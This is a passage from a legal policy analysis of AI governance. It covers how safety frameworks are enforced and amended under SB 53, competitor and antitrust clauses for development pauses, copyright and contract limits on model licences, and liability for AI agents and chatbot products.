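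The state judges a company's compliance against the framework as the company wrote it. If a framework requires a safeguard "unless a competitor has released a comparable model without it", a company that drops the safeguard after such a release has complied. SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including the criteria that trigger updates, but sets no minimum level of safety for most of them. A company that fears penalties may therefore make vaguer promises. Gluck suggests that New York may expect slightly more detail, because its law requires developers to describe how they "handle" these subjects, while California's uses the word "approach".

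Companies can also change their frameworks. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York and Illinois adopted the same rule. Nobody has to approve the change, and the laws set no standard for the justification.

The order in which a company changes its framework, releases a model and publishes the change matters. Suppose a framework forbids the release of a model until outside testers have examined it. On 31 May the company's board deletes this requirement, on 1 June the company releases the model, and on 30 June it publishes the new framework with its reasons. The company has met the 30-day deadline and could argue that it complied with the framework in force on 1 June. For a month, however, the published framework would have included a requirement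 that the company had already deleted. The state could argue that the old framework was the only one published on 1 June and that the company broke it, or that leaving the old text online was a misleading statement about compliance.

A company can close this gap voluntarily:

> *Changes.* A change to this framework takes effect 30 days after the Company publishes the change and the reasons for it. A change that weakens a safeguard does not apply to a model whose training began before publication. In an emergency the board may shorten the 30 days, but only to strengthen a safeguard.

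The middle sentence stops a company from lowering a standard because a particular model is about to fail it. It will sometimes hold a company to a test that has turned out to be useless, so some companies will want an exception for tests that an outside expert has rejected.

States can tighten the procedure too. New York's office can issue rules requiring additional reports or publications, including delivery of frameworks to the office, and could perhaps ask for earlier notice of changes. In Illinois, the annual auditor will have to describe any material deviation from the Act's framework requirements and the reasons for it. An auditor who sees that the board made its decision on 31 May, one day before the 1 June release, will probably mention both dates.

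### Clauses about rivals' conduct

Developers have written fallbacks in case a competitor is less careful. Their 2025 frameworks offer three models, though the companies have kept revising their policies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 has the most complete clause. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

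Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had an earlier trigger, since a rival needed only to be on track to pass a capability threshold imminently without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause set no floor like OpenAI's. The policy was firmer on amendments, which the board had to approve after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and which Anthropic promised to publish before they took effect. A new version in February 2026 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

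Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 was the loosest. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify an event that would determine whether Google adopted them.

In all three cases the company that benefits from the trigger also decides whether it has occurred. OpenAI's conditions make a false claim harder to defend, but an outsider would need confidential information about two companies' safeguards to check it. None of the clauses requires the company to return to its original standard if the rival later adds safeguards or withdraws its model. A drafter could require an independent evaluator to confirm the trigger, and could restore the original safeguards after 90 days unless the evaluator confirms it again.

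### A joint pause and antitrust law

Many of these clauses exist because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. An agreement among competitors to slow down together would address that problem, but it may be illegal.

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to limit output are among the most suspect. A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled against them because their argument assumed that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who agreed to pause for a few weeks to fix a known danger could argue that their agreement was far narrower than a permanent ban on bidding, but no court has decided whether that would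 make it lawful.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Their claim is difficult because, under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an actual agreement. Statements addressed to the government also have some protection as petitions.

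The companies' leaders disagree about how much antitrust law limits their cooperation on safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

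Guidance would help less than a statute. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a proposed arrangement, but this does not bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. A framework that promises to pause "if other leading developers agree to do the same" therefore rests on an unsafe legal assumption. It could also look like an invitation to make the very agreement that the law may forbid. A safer clause starts with what the company will do alone:

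> *Pause.* The Company will stop training any model that fails the Containment Test until the model passes, regardless of what other developers do. *Joint pause.* The Company will take part in a coordinated pause if a law or binding government order requires it, or if a law protects participants from both public and private antitrust claims. *Fallback.* If the Company believes that a coordinated pause is necessary but unlawful, it must send its evidence to the Government within seven days and publish a summary.

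One objection is that a company that never wanted to pause can use the clause as an easy way out: it can support a joint pause in public, cite antitrust law and carry on. The first term limits this, because legal doubt about an agreement does not affect a duty that the company performs alone. But the company chooses the test, and a company that expects to lose ground by pausing has a reason to choose one that is easy to pass. The fallback produces evidence rather than a pause, so it is worth little unless a government is prepared to act on that evidence.

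### Government orders that override a commitment

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" for government access to models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

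An order to withdraw a model can conflict with commitments such as giving outside researchers continued access or warning customers before a model is withdrawn, though it rarely conflicts with a promise to be careful. A framework that requires tests before "deployment" may also leave unclear whether a model that returns after 19 days must be tested again.

The opposite order would be harder to deal with. A government might require a developer to supply a model without a safeguard that its framework promises, or forbid it to publish an incident. If a valid federal order leaves no room for compliance with SB 53, the state duty gives way. The framework, however, might still contain an absolute promise, and customers or investors who relied on it could complain. A short clause can set out what happens:

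> If a binding government order prevents the Company from keeping a commitment, the Company is excused only to the extent and for as long as the order requires, and it must use the closest lawful safeguard. Within five days, the Company must publish which commitment it has suspended and why. If the order forbids this, the Company must keep a full record for five years and publish it as soon as it lawfully can. Before it restores a withdrawn model, the Company must repeat any test whose result may have changed. A request that the Company may lawfully refuse, a contract term that it accepted, and an order that it asked for do not count as orders under this clause.

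Without the exclusions, a company could escape an inconvenient promise by signing a government contract that conflicts with it, much as SB 53's exception for federal contracts allows. It can still be unclear whether a government is ordering something or requesting it. A company threatened with export controls may comply with a "voluntary" request because refusal would be ruinous. Treating such a request as an order would excuse almost any concession to a powerful customer, but treating it as a free choice would put the company in breach for something it could not realistically avoid. The clause treats it as a free choice, so the company must either insist on a formal order or amend its framework and publish its reasons.

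Secrecy weakens the clause further. If an order forbids publication, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is obeying a real order or inventing an excuse. SB 53 addresses a similar problem with redacted documents by requiring the developer to describe, as far as it safely can, the type of redaction and the reason for it, and to keep the full text for five years. A framework could require a director who does not work for the company to read the order and confirm that it exists.

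## Model licences when ownership of weights and outputs is uncertain

Unlike a legislature, a developer usually has to rely on a licence to control what other people do with its model, and that licence may bind far fewer people than its wording suggests.

A copyright licence permits what would otherwise infringe, and anyone who breaks its conditions loses that permission. If nobody holds copyright in a model's weights, nobody needs the permission, so losing it has no effect, even if the weights were released under a licence such as GPLv3. The developer can then enforce only the promises that people have actually made to it.

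Even a valid copyright does not make every licence term enforceable through copyright law. US courts distinguish conditions, which limit what the licence permits, from covenants, which are ordinary promises. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a term of a game's licence infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. The game's ban on automated play failed this test, and a ban on using a model for political campaigning could fail it too.

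### Copyright in weights

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that most restrictions on the use of AI models would be hard to enforce in US courts. They knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction under such terms, although people break them openly and often.

They argue first that copyright probably does not protect the weights, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an algorithm sets the billions of individual numbers. Second, copyright excludes systems and processes, and weights are valuable because of what they make a computer do.

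A developer could argue that copyright should protect weights because courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can hardly read it. Downloading a model also copies the whole file, as pirating a program does. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no such source text. This is probably right for most of a model. It is less certain where staff wrote thousands of training examples by hand, but the developer would still have to show that the weights contain the staff's expression.

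The developer could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. The selection would have to be creative, and taking everything available on the web is not creative. Even if the dataset qualified for copyright, the weights would rarely resemble it closely enough to count as a version of it.

A more inventive approach is to write a poem, train the model until it memorises the poem, and claim that the weights contain a copy. This might work under the Munich court's reasoning in the GEMA case, at least for the poem. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try it, because authors and publishers are making the same argument against developers.

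Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the weights. That helps little, because users can usually run the same weights with other software.

### Copyright in outputs

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the law on AI outputs by applying to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain* records that he named his AI system as the sole author and described the picture as created autonomously by a machine. The Copyright Office refused the application, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* summarises the ruling as requiring meaningful human creative authorship.

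The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The denial ended Thaler's case but did not endorse the appeals court's reasoning. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026) notes that the Court can still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case. Because Thaler claimed no creative role, his case did not settle how much a person must contribute for a work to be copyrightable.

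The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on the copyrightability of AI outputs that, with the systems then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to be its author. A person can still own copyright in their own text or drawing if it remains perceptible in the output, in a creative arrangement of outputs, or in sufficiently creative changes to them. The Office had already taken this approach to the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, registering the book as a compilation but refusing protection for the individual AI-generated images. Courts need not follow the Office, but if they do, any copyright in an output will normally belong to the user, not the developer.

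Under UK law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", as quoted in Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. That could mean the developer that trained the model or the user who wrote the prompt. A developer could also argue that its weights are a computer-generated work, and that it is their author because it arranged the training.

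UK copyright protection for works with no human author may not last. The UK Government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the government would prefer to end this protection while continuing to protect AI-assisted works to which a person has contributed creatively. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) reports that the government deferred the decision pending further monitoring. Other countries may treat such works differently. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* mentions that Chinese courts have found copyright in some AI-generated works.

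The same picture may therefore have no owner in New York but an owner in London, at least until Parliament repeals the rule. A licence for worldwide use has to work in both places.

### Whether a contract can fill the gap

If copyright does not apply, a developer can use a contract instead. US courts generally enforce online terms that the user clicked to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. A notice beside a sign-in button falls between these two cases. Henderson and Lemley found that several large AI companies met the standard. Copies of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often circulate without terms to accept.

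Federal copyright law may still preempt a claim under a valid contract. Contract claims arise under state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts read section 301 to cover some material that copyright does not protect, because states could otherwise restore rights that Congress chose to withhold. Courts disagree about when a contract creates an equivalent right.

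In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. The Second Circuit took a different view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that federal law preempted its claim because the claim amounted to control over copying. An AI company that forbids others to train on outputs it does not own is in much the same position as Genius.

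In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from X, which held only a licence from the users who wrote them. William Alsup, a California trial judge, held that enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law because it would give X a private copyright system of its own. He distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between sophisticated parties. A developer that negotiates with a few large customers therefore has a better chance of enforcing its licence terms than one that relies on terms posted on a web page.

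Henderson and Lemley expect different restrictions to fare differently:

| Restriction | Risk of preemption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No training of competing models on outputs | Highest | It controls copying and reuse, and suppresses competition |
| Non-commercial use only | Depends on the court | It resembles a demand for payment, which usually escapes preemption |
| No harmful uses, such as impersonation | Lower | It concerns the purpose of the use more than the copying |

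Henderson and Lemley's argument against copyright in weights partly undermines their argument for preemption. Section 301 applies only to works within the general subject matter of copyright, and they describe weights as a functional process. In *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit held that ideas fall outside that subject matter, so federal law did not preempt a claim about them. Henderson and Lemley call the decision an outlier that conflicts with earlier rulings, but a developer could use it to argue that the less weights resemble a copyrightable work, the less likely federal law is to preempt contracts about them.

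Other laws add little against someone who obtained a model lawfully. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works, but nobody has to bypass anything to use published weights. The Copyright Office has also said that getting around a model's refusals does not violate that ban. Under *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a person with lawful access to a computer system does not commit hacking merely by breaking the rules on its use. Trade secret law permits reverse engineering, and it protects a secret shared with the world only if there is an enforceable confidentiality agreement. These limits do not protect someone who breaks into a developer's servers and takes unreleased weights.

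Developers also have a reason to avoid testing these questions in court. Many trained their models on data from websites whose terms forbid scraping, the automated copying of pages. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its own terms, those websites could use the precedent against it.

### Control through access

McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, describes AI companies that already have much of the control that copyright would deny them. McCabe, a former chief intellectual property counsel at the outsourcing company Genpact, argues that they get it by combining several ordinary terms:

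- The company sells a service, so the model stays on its own machines.
- The customer owns only the "output", which means the response to a prompt.
- Improvements to the service belong to the company, whoever's data produced them.
- The company keeps every right that the contract does not mention.
- The customer may not reverse-engineer the model or use outputs to train a competing one.

McCabe's main example is a bank that licenses a fraud detection system from a vendor. The bank's transactions and corrections make the system more accurate. When the contract ends, the vendor sells the improved system to the bank's competitors, and the bank keeps none of what the model learned. McCabe calls such assets "contractual derivatives" because the vendor controls them through an agreement rather than copyright.

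Henderson and Lemley call the same kinds of terms a mirage, but their account and this one mostly concern different situations. The fraud vendor doesn't need a court to keep the weights from the bank, because it never hands them over. It can also close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. A developer that publishes its weights gives up both kinds of control and depends on courts to enforce its terms.

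McCabe proposes that courts look harder at a contract, without automatically striking it down, if it gives one party exclusive control over learning that copyright leaves unprotected. They would ask whether the customer could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcement would recreate a right that copyright law withholds. A vendor can cite *ProCD* against this proposal.

McCabe's argument about consent is also weaker for a bank than for a consumer. In his example the contract expressly gives the vendor "internal parameter updates", so the bank's lawyers could have objected even if they could not put a price on them. McCabe replies that vendors rarely negotiate these terms, even with large customers. A customer with enough bargaining power should still ask for a term that works whoever owns the weights:

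> *Trained versions.* The Vendor must keep any version of the Model trained on the Bank's data separate from other versions, use it only for the Bank, and delete it when this contract ends.

### How output terms deal with doubtful rights

Many AI companies' terms give users whatever rights the company has in outputs, without claiming that it has any. For example, OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, which Henderson and Lemley collected, assign users OpenAI's "right, title, and interest, if any". The words "if any" add a reservation clause to the assignment. The user receives the copyright if the UK rule makes OpenAI the author of a picture, but OpenAI has not promised a right it lacks if nobody owns the picture. The clause also uses "hereby assign", the wording that Stanford's invention form lacked.

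In its terms for Gemini, Google says it "won't claim ownership" of content Gemini generates. That protects the user from Google but may not help against anyone else. If Google owned the copyright in a generated picture under UK law, the user would have only Google's promise, and probably could not sue someone who copied the picture.

Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 make the assignment of rights in outputs subject to the user's compliance with them. This gives users a reason to comply, but a publisher that buys a picture from a user cannot tell whether the user once broke a rule and so never received the rights. A clause that assigns the rights unconditionally and deals with misuse separately avoids this problem.

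### How licences deal with doubtful rights in weights

The Open Database License, which OpenStreetMap uses for its map data, licenses both copyright and the database right, and is also a contract between the licensor and the user. If one of these three legal bases is missing in some country, another may still support the licence's conditions. The main condition is that anyone who publishes an adapted database must offer it under the same licence.

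Creative Commons made the opposite choice in version 4.0, whose conditions apply only where the user needs permission. The Open Database License gives licensors more control in the United States, where no database right exists, but only over people who have accepted it. A US court could also refuse to enforce a condition on copying unprotected facts because it is too similar to the terms in the *Genius* case.

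A drafter who adapts this structure for weights should expect little protection from the EU database right. It covers collections of independent items that people can look up individually, but a single weight means almost nothing by itself.

The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence is for developers who want to let others use their models freely. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, and reported that NVIDIA had adopted it for 19 models. The licence lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under all copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in them. The Model Materials include the weights and any data, documents and software that come with them. The licence imposes no obligations on outputs.

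The licence works however courts rule on ownership, because it gives users permission if the weights are protected, and users need none otherwise. The developer risks losing only two modest terms. One requires people who pass the materials on to keep the licence and notices, and the other ends all rights under the licence for a user who sues anyone claiming that the materials infringe.

During the OSI's review, Colagioia (2026, *For Approval*), a self-described non-lawyer, objected that models are the kind of thing that cannot be copyrighted. He had earlier asked what rights the licence could grant in that case. The lawyer Chestek (2026, *For Approval*) replied that the package will probably include copyrightable works, that database rights may apply, and that nobody yet knows which legal regime, if any, protects models. She did not think a licence should fail because its enforcement might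 rest on something other than copyright.

Her answer is convincing on the permission but leaves a gap in the contract. Under OpenMDW, you accept the terms "by exercising rights granted to you under this agreement". If no rights exist in the weights, someone who downloads only the weights can argue that they exercised none and so never accepted the terms. A drafter who wants the contract to work without copyright should tie acceptance to an act, such as clicking a button before the download starts.

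The clause on lawsuits caused more dispute. In version 1.0, which SPDX's *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0* reproduces, only patent suits end the licence. Version 1.1 adds copyright suits, so a photographer who uses the model and sues because it memorised her pictures would lose her licence. *For Approval* (Duan, 2026) pointed out that the Model Materials could include a database of verbatim text that the model looks up, and that the people who wrote that text would face the same choice between suing and keeping their licence. Chestek suggested that the OSI consider version 1.0 instead and revisit the addition of copyright suits when the law on training is more settled.

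The threat of losing permission is also weak if the licensor has few rights to enforce. A photographer who loses permission to use unprotected weights can keep using them, though she may need different software.

The OSI's Open Source AI Definition of 2024 requires that people be free to use, study, change and share a model's parameters, but it does not prescribe how the law should secure that freedom. It allows that parameters may be "free by their nature" or may need a licence. This reservation clause works because the OSI only has to check whether people are free to use the model, whereas a developer that wants to restrict use cannot leave the question of ownership open as easily.

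Meta's Llama licences are restrictive. The Llama 3 licence of April 2024 refers to "Meta's ownership of Llama Materials", so it assumes that Meta owns them, a question OpenMDW leaves open. Llama 2's licence banned using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. Version 3.1 dropped that ban but required developers who build on Llama to put "Llama" at the start of their model's name.

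In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub takedown notices about unofficial copies of an earlier Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as the model spread and people contested the notices. Takedown notices assert copyright, so they are unreliable for a developer that may not hold copyright in its model's weights.

### A use restriction with three legal bases

Suppose a developer offers a model both through its website and as a download. It wants to stop people from using the model to impersonate others or to train a competitor. Customers must click to accept these terms before they get access:

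> (1) A restricted use is (a) using the Model to impersonate a real person in order to deceive, or (b) using the Model's outputs to train a competing model. The two restrictions are separate. (2) Where copyright, database right or a similar right protects the Model, the Developer permits anyone to copy and run it, except for a restricted use. (3) In return for access, the Customer promises not to make a restricted use, whether or not any such right exists. The Customer also promises not to give the weights to anyone who has not accepted these terms with the Developer. (4) The Developer may close the account of a Customer who breaks a promise, and that Customer may not use the Developer's website again without written consent. (5) Nothing in these terms admits that any right exists, or does not exist, in the weights or outputs.

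The two restrictions are separate so that a court can remove (b), which is more likely to fail, without affecting (a). The reservation covers both answers because the developer may want to claim copyright in one country while denying in another that its weights contain anyone's work.

Suppose a direct customer, a marketing company in New York, accepts the terms and uses the model to imitate a politician's voice in calls to voters. The developer's best claim rests on the company's promise to follow those terms, since restriction (a) protects people from deception and has little to do with copying. The developer may struggle to prove its losses. Closing the account is quicker and needs no proof of loss, but it does not stop the company from running weights it has already downloaded. If the company gets back into the website by evading the login controls, the developer has a stronger claim under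 the hacking laws.

If the same company trains a competing model on the outputs, the developer's claim under the licence may be preempted under *Genius*, a decision of the federal appeals court that covers New York. The developer might avoid this by choosing the federal court in Chicago, which follows *ProCD*, but not by choosing Illinois law, because preemption is a matter of federal law. Against a consumer in the EU, the licence would also have to satisfy the rules on unfair terms.

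A customer breaks the second promise by posting the weights on a public site without the terms. A student downloads them and uses the model to impersonate a teacher. The student has promised nothing and has no account to close, so only the rights term could apply. If a court held that copyright protects the weights, the student would have permission to copy and run the model for ordinary purposes but not for impersonation. The developer would still have to show that the restriction is a condition and not merely a covenant. If the weights have no protection, the developer has no claim against the student under the licence, though the teacher may have one under other laws.

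If the developer can identify the customer who posted the weights, it can sue that customer, but even a large award would not retrieve the copies. To limit circulation, a developer could permit only customers, instead of "anyone", to copy the model. This would make every innocent downloader an infringer wherever the weights are protected, and would change nothing where they are not.

A rival company buys a dataset of the model's answers that users have posted online and trains on it. The rival has never opened an account with the developer. The rights term does not help the developer, because the rival copied only the outputs, in which the developer probably owns no copyright. The users may not have broken the terms either, since those terms let them share outputs.

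The developer could forbid customers to share outputs with anyone who trains models. Few customers would accept that, because they want to publish what they make and cannot know who will read it. If a rival paid customers to collect outputs, the developer might claim that the rival induced them to break their contracts. But courts have often rejected such claims, or found them preempted, when the complaint was really about copying.

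### Strangers to the licence

A licence cannot bind someone who never agreed to it, however it is worded. If courts decide that nobody owns weights and outputs, better drafting will not give a licence the force of a property right or a statute.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer therefore has to decide how much control it needs. If a particular misuse would be intolerable, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, where it can refuse access. Once the weights are public, the licence terms are useful mainly for restraining identifiable customers who have something to lose and for stating what the developer considers acceptable. The terms can also do harm, because careful researchers may obey a doubtful ban on testing a model's safeguards while people with bad intentions ignore it.

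Legislators can make the same mistake as developers. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to watermark outputs, meaning to mark them as AI-generated, and to use licences that make others preserve the watermarking feature. Henderson and Lemley point out that this achieves little if the licences are unenforceable, and they recommend that legislatures restrict harmful conduct directly. A state could write:

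> *Watermarks.* Nobody may knowingly remove or disable a model's watermarking feature in order to deceive others, whether or not that person has accepted a licence for the model.

This applies to the student with the re-uploaded copy, which no licence is certain to do. It could still fail a free speech challenge, and the state would still have to find the student to enforce it.

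## Rules for AI agents when agency and liability are unsettled

A licence binds only someone who accepts it, and it may now be an AI agent that clicks "accept". The law is unsettled on whether that click binds the agent's user, especially if the agent exceeded its instructions. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, even though agency law seems the obvious place to look for an answer.

### Why agency law fits badly

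The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent owes the principal duties of loyalty and care. The law does not recognise an AI system as a person who can consent or owe duties, even though it can follow instructions. A comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

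When a hotel's human buyer orders more than the hotel allowed, the order still binds the hotel if the hotel gave the supplier reason to believe the buyer had authority. Otherwise, the supplier can usually claim its loss from the buyer, because anyone who contracts for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. The supplier has no such fallback when the buyer is software, which has no money and cannot be sued.

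An employer generally pays for injuries an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the law treats an AI agent as only a tool, an injured person may have to prove that its user was careless or that the tool was defective.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

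Drafts often mistakenly use the answer to one legal question to settle another. Three questions are separate: whether a contract made through an AI system binds its user, who pays for harm, and whether the system could ever hold rights or duties. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog is not a legal person and cannot make a contract.

### Contracts made through an AI agent

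The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has enacted in some form. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review. Section 14, which appears in Minnesota's *Automated Transactions*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. Ordinary contract law determines the contract's terms.

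Section 14 removes the objection that no human saw the order, but it does not settle what happens if the electronic agent exceeded its instructions. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the official comment includes acts of that person's electronic agent. The drafters mainly had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw autonomous systems and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

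The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects a contract made by an electronic agent only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so its protection depends on other law.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed attribution directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL models.

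Article 7 of the Model Law contains four rules:

1. Between the parties to a contract, a procedure they have agreed on determines whose action it was.
2. If there is no such procedure, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The guide calls this "the fallback rule".
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough by itself to defeat attribution.
4. Attribution does not determine the legal consequences, such as liability.

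An AI agent often runs on another company's servers, so it may not be obvious who the user is. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited. A hotel that sets an agent's budget and receives the goods would normally be the user, even if it didn't know about a particular order. The software company that hosts the agent would not be the user, and the Model Law does not affect any claim the hotel has against that company.

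Article 8, an optional exception, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree otherwise. Some participants thought a separate rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law, so UNCITRAL let each country decide whether to adopt it.

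A user may find the first condition hard to meet, because anyone who knows that AI agents occasionally make wild errors can reasonably expect one, at least in general terms. The second condition is awkward to apply if the supplier also uses an AI agent and no person there saw the order.

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades between automated accounts at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed them. The trading firm that had profited sued and won. The exchange argued that the trades were void for mistake, so the court examined what the firm's programmer knew or believed. It found that he had not expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

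The majority's test suits a program that always turns the same inputs into the same outputs, but it is much less suitable for an agent built on a language model, because no programmer chose the price. UNCITRAL considered adding guidance on state of mind but left the matter to judges. SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty by treating the act as if a human had committed it, but a contract dispute about mistake usually depends on what a real person knew. The parties can avoid that inquiry by agreeing on a measurable sign of a mistake, such as the size of the order.

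### Who pays for harm in the EU

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products. Under both, an injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new Directive defines "product" to include software. Its preamble mentions AI systems and covers software supplied through the cloud, so a claimant does not have to argue that an AI agent is like a physical product. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

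The Directive covers death, injury and some damage to property and data, but only for natural persons. A hotel that must pay for an unwanted order therefore has no claim under it. The preamble also excludes information from the meaning of "product". Under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not defective merely because it printed harmful health advice. A company might use that reasoning to argue that its agent's bad advice is information. The injured person could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice.

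In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped claimants in fault-based cases prove that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims, such as a claim that a company used an AI agent carelessly. A 2023 contract that divided losses "according to the AI Liability Directive" would now refer to a law that was never adopted.

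### Whether an AI app is a product in the US

No general US statute settles whether an AI app is a product, so courts have had to decide. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to fictional characters on the company's app, Character.AI.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The claims against Google also went ahead, partly because the mother alleged that Google had supplied a component. The judge was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

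The ruling is a weak precedent because the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. The judge refused to let the defendants appeal immediately (National Law Review), and Character.AI later settled (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this may give plaintiffs false hope, but he also thinks such suits could overwhelm the industry.

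California courts disagree about the related question of whether social media platforms are products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the trial court in *K.G.M.* held that they are not, but that the plaintiffs won on negligence. A clause that assigns only "product liability" to a vendor would therefore not have covered the loss.

More rulings on chatbots are likely. In February, a California judge brought together at least nine suits against OpenAI (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In one of them, the parents of Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). In a different case in May, Google argued instead that product liability does not suit a chatbot's changing outputs at all (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported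 In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### California's ban on blaming the AI

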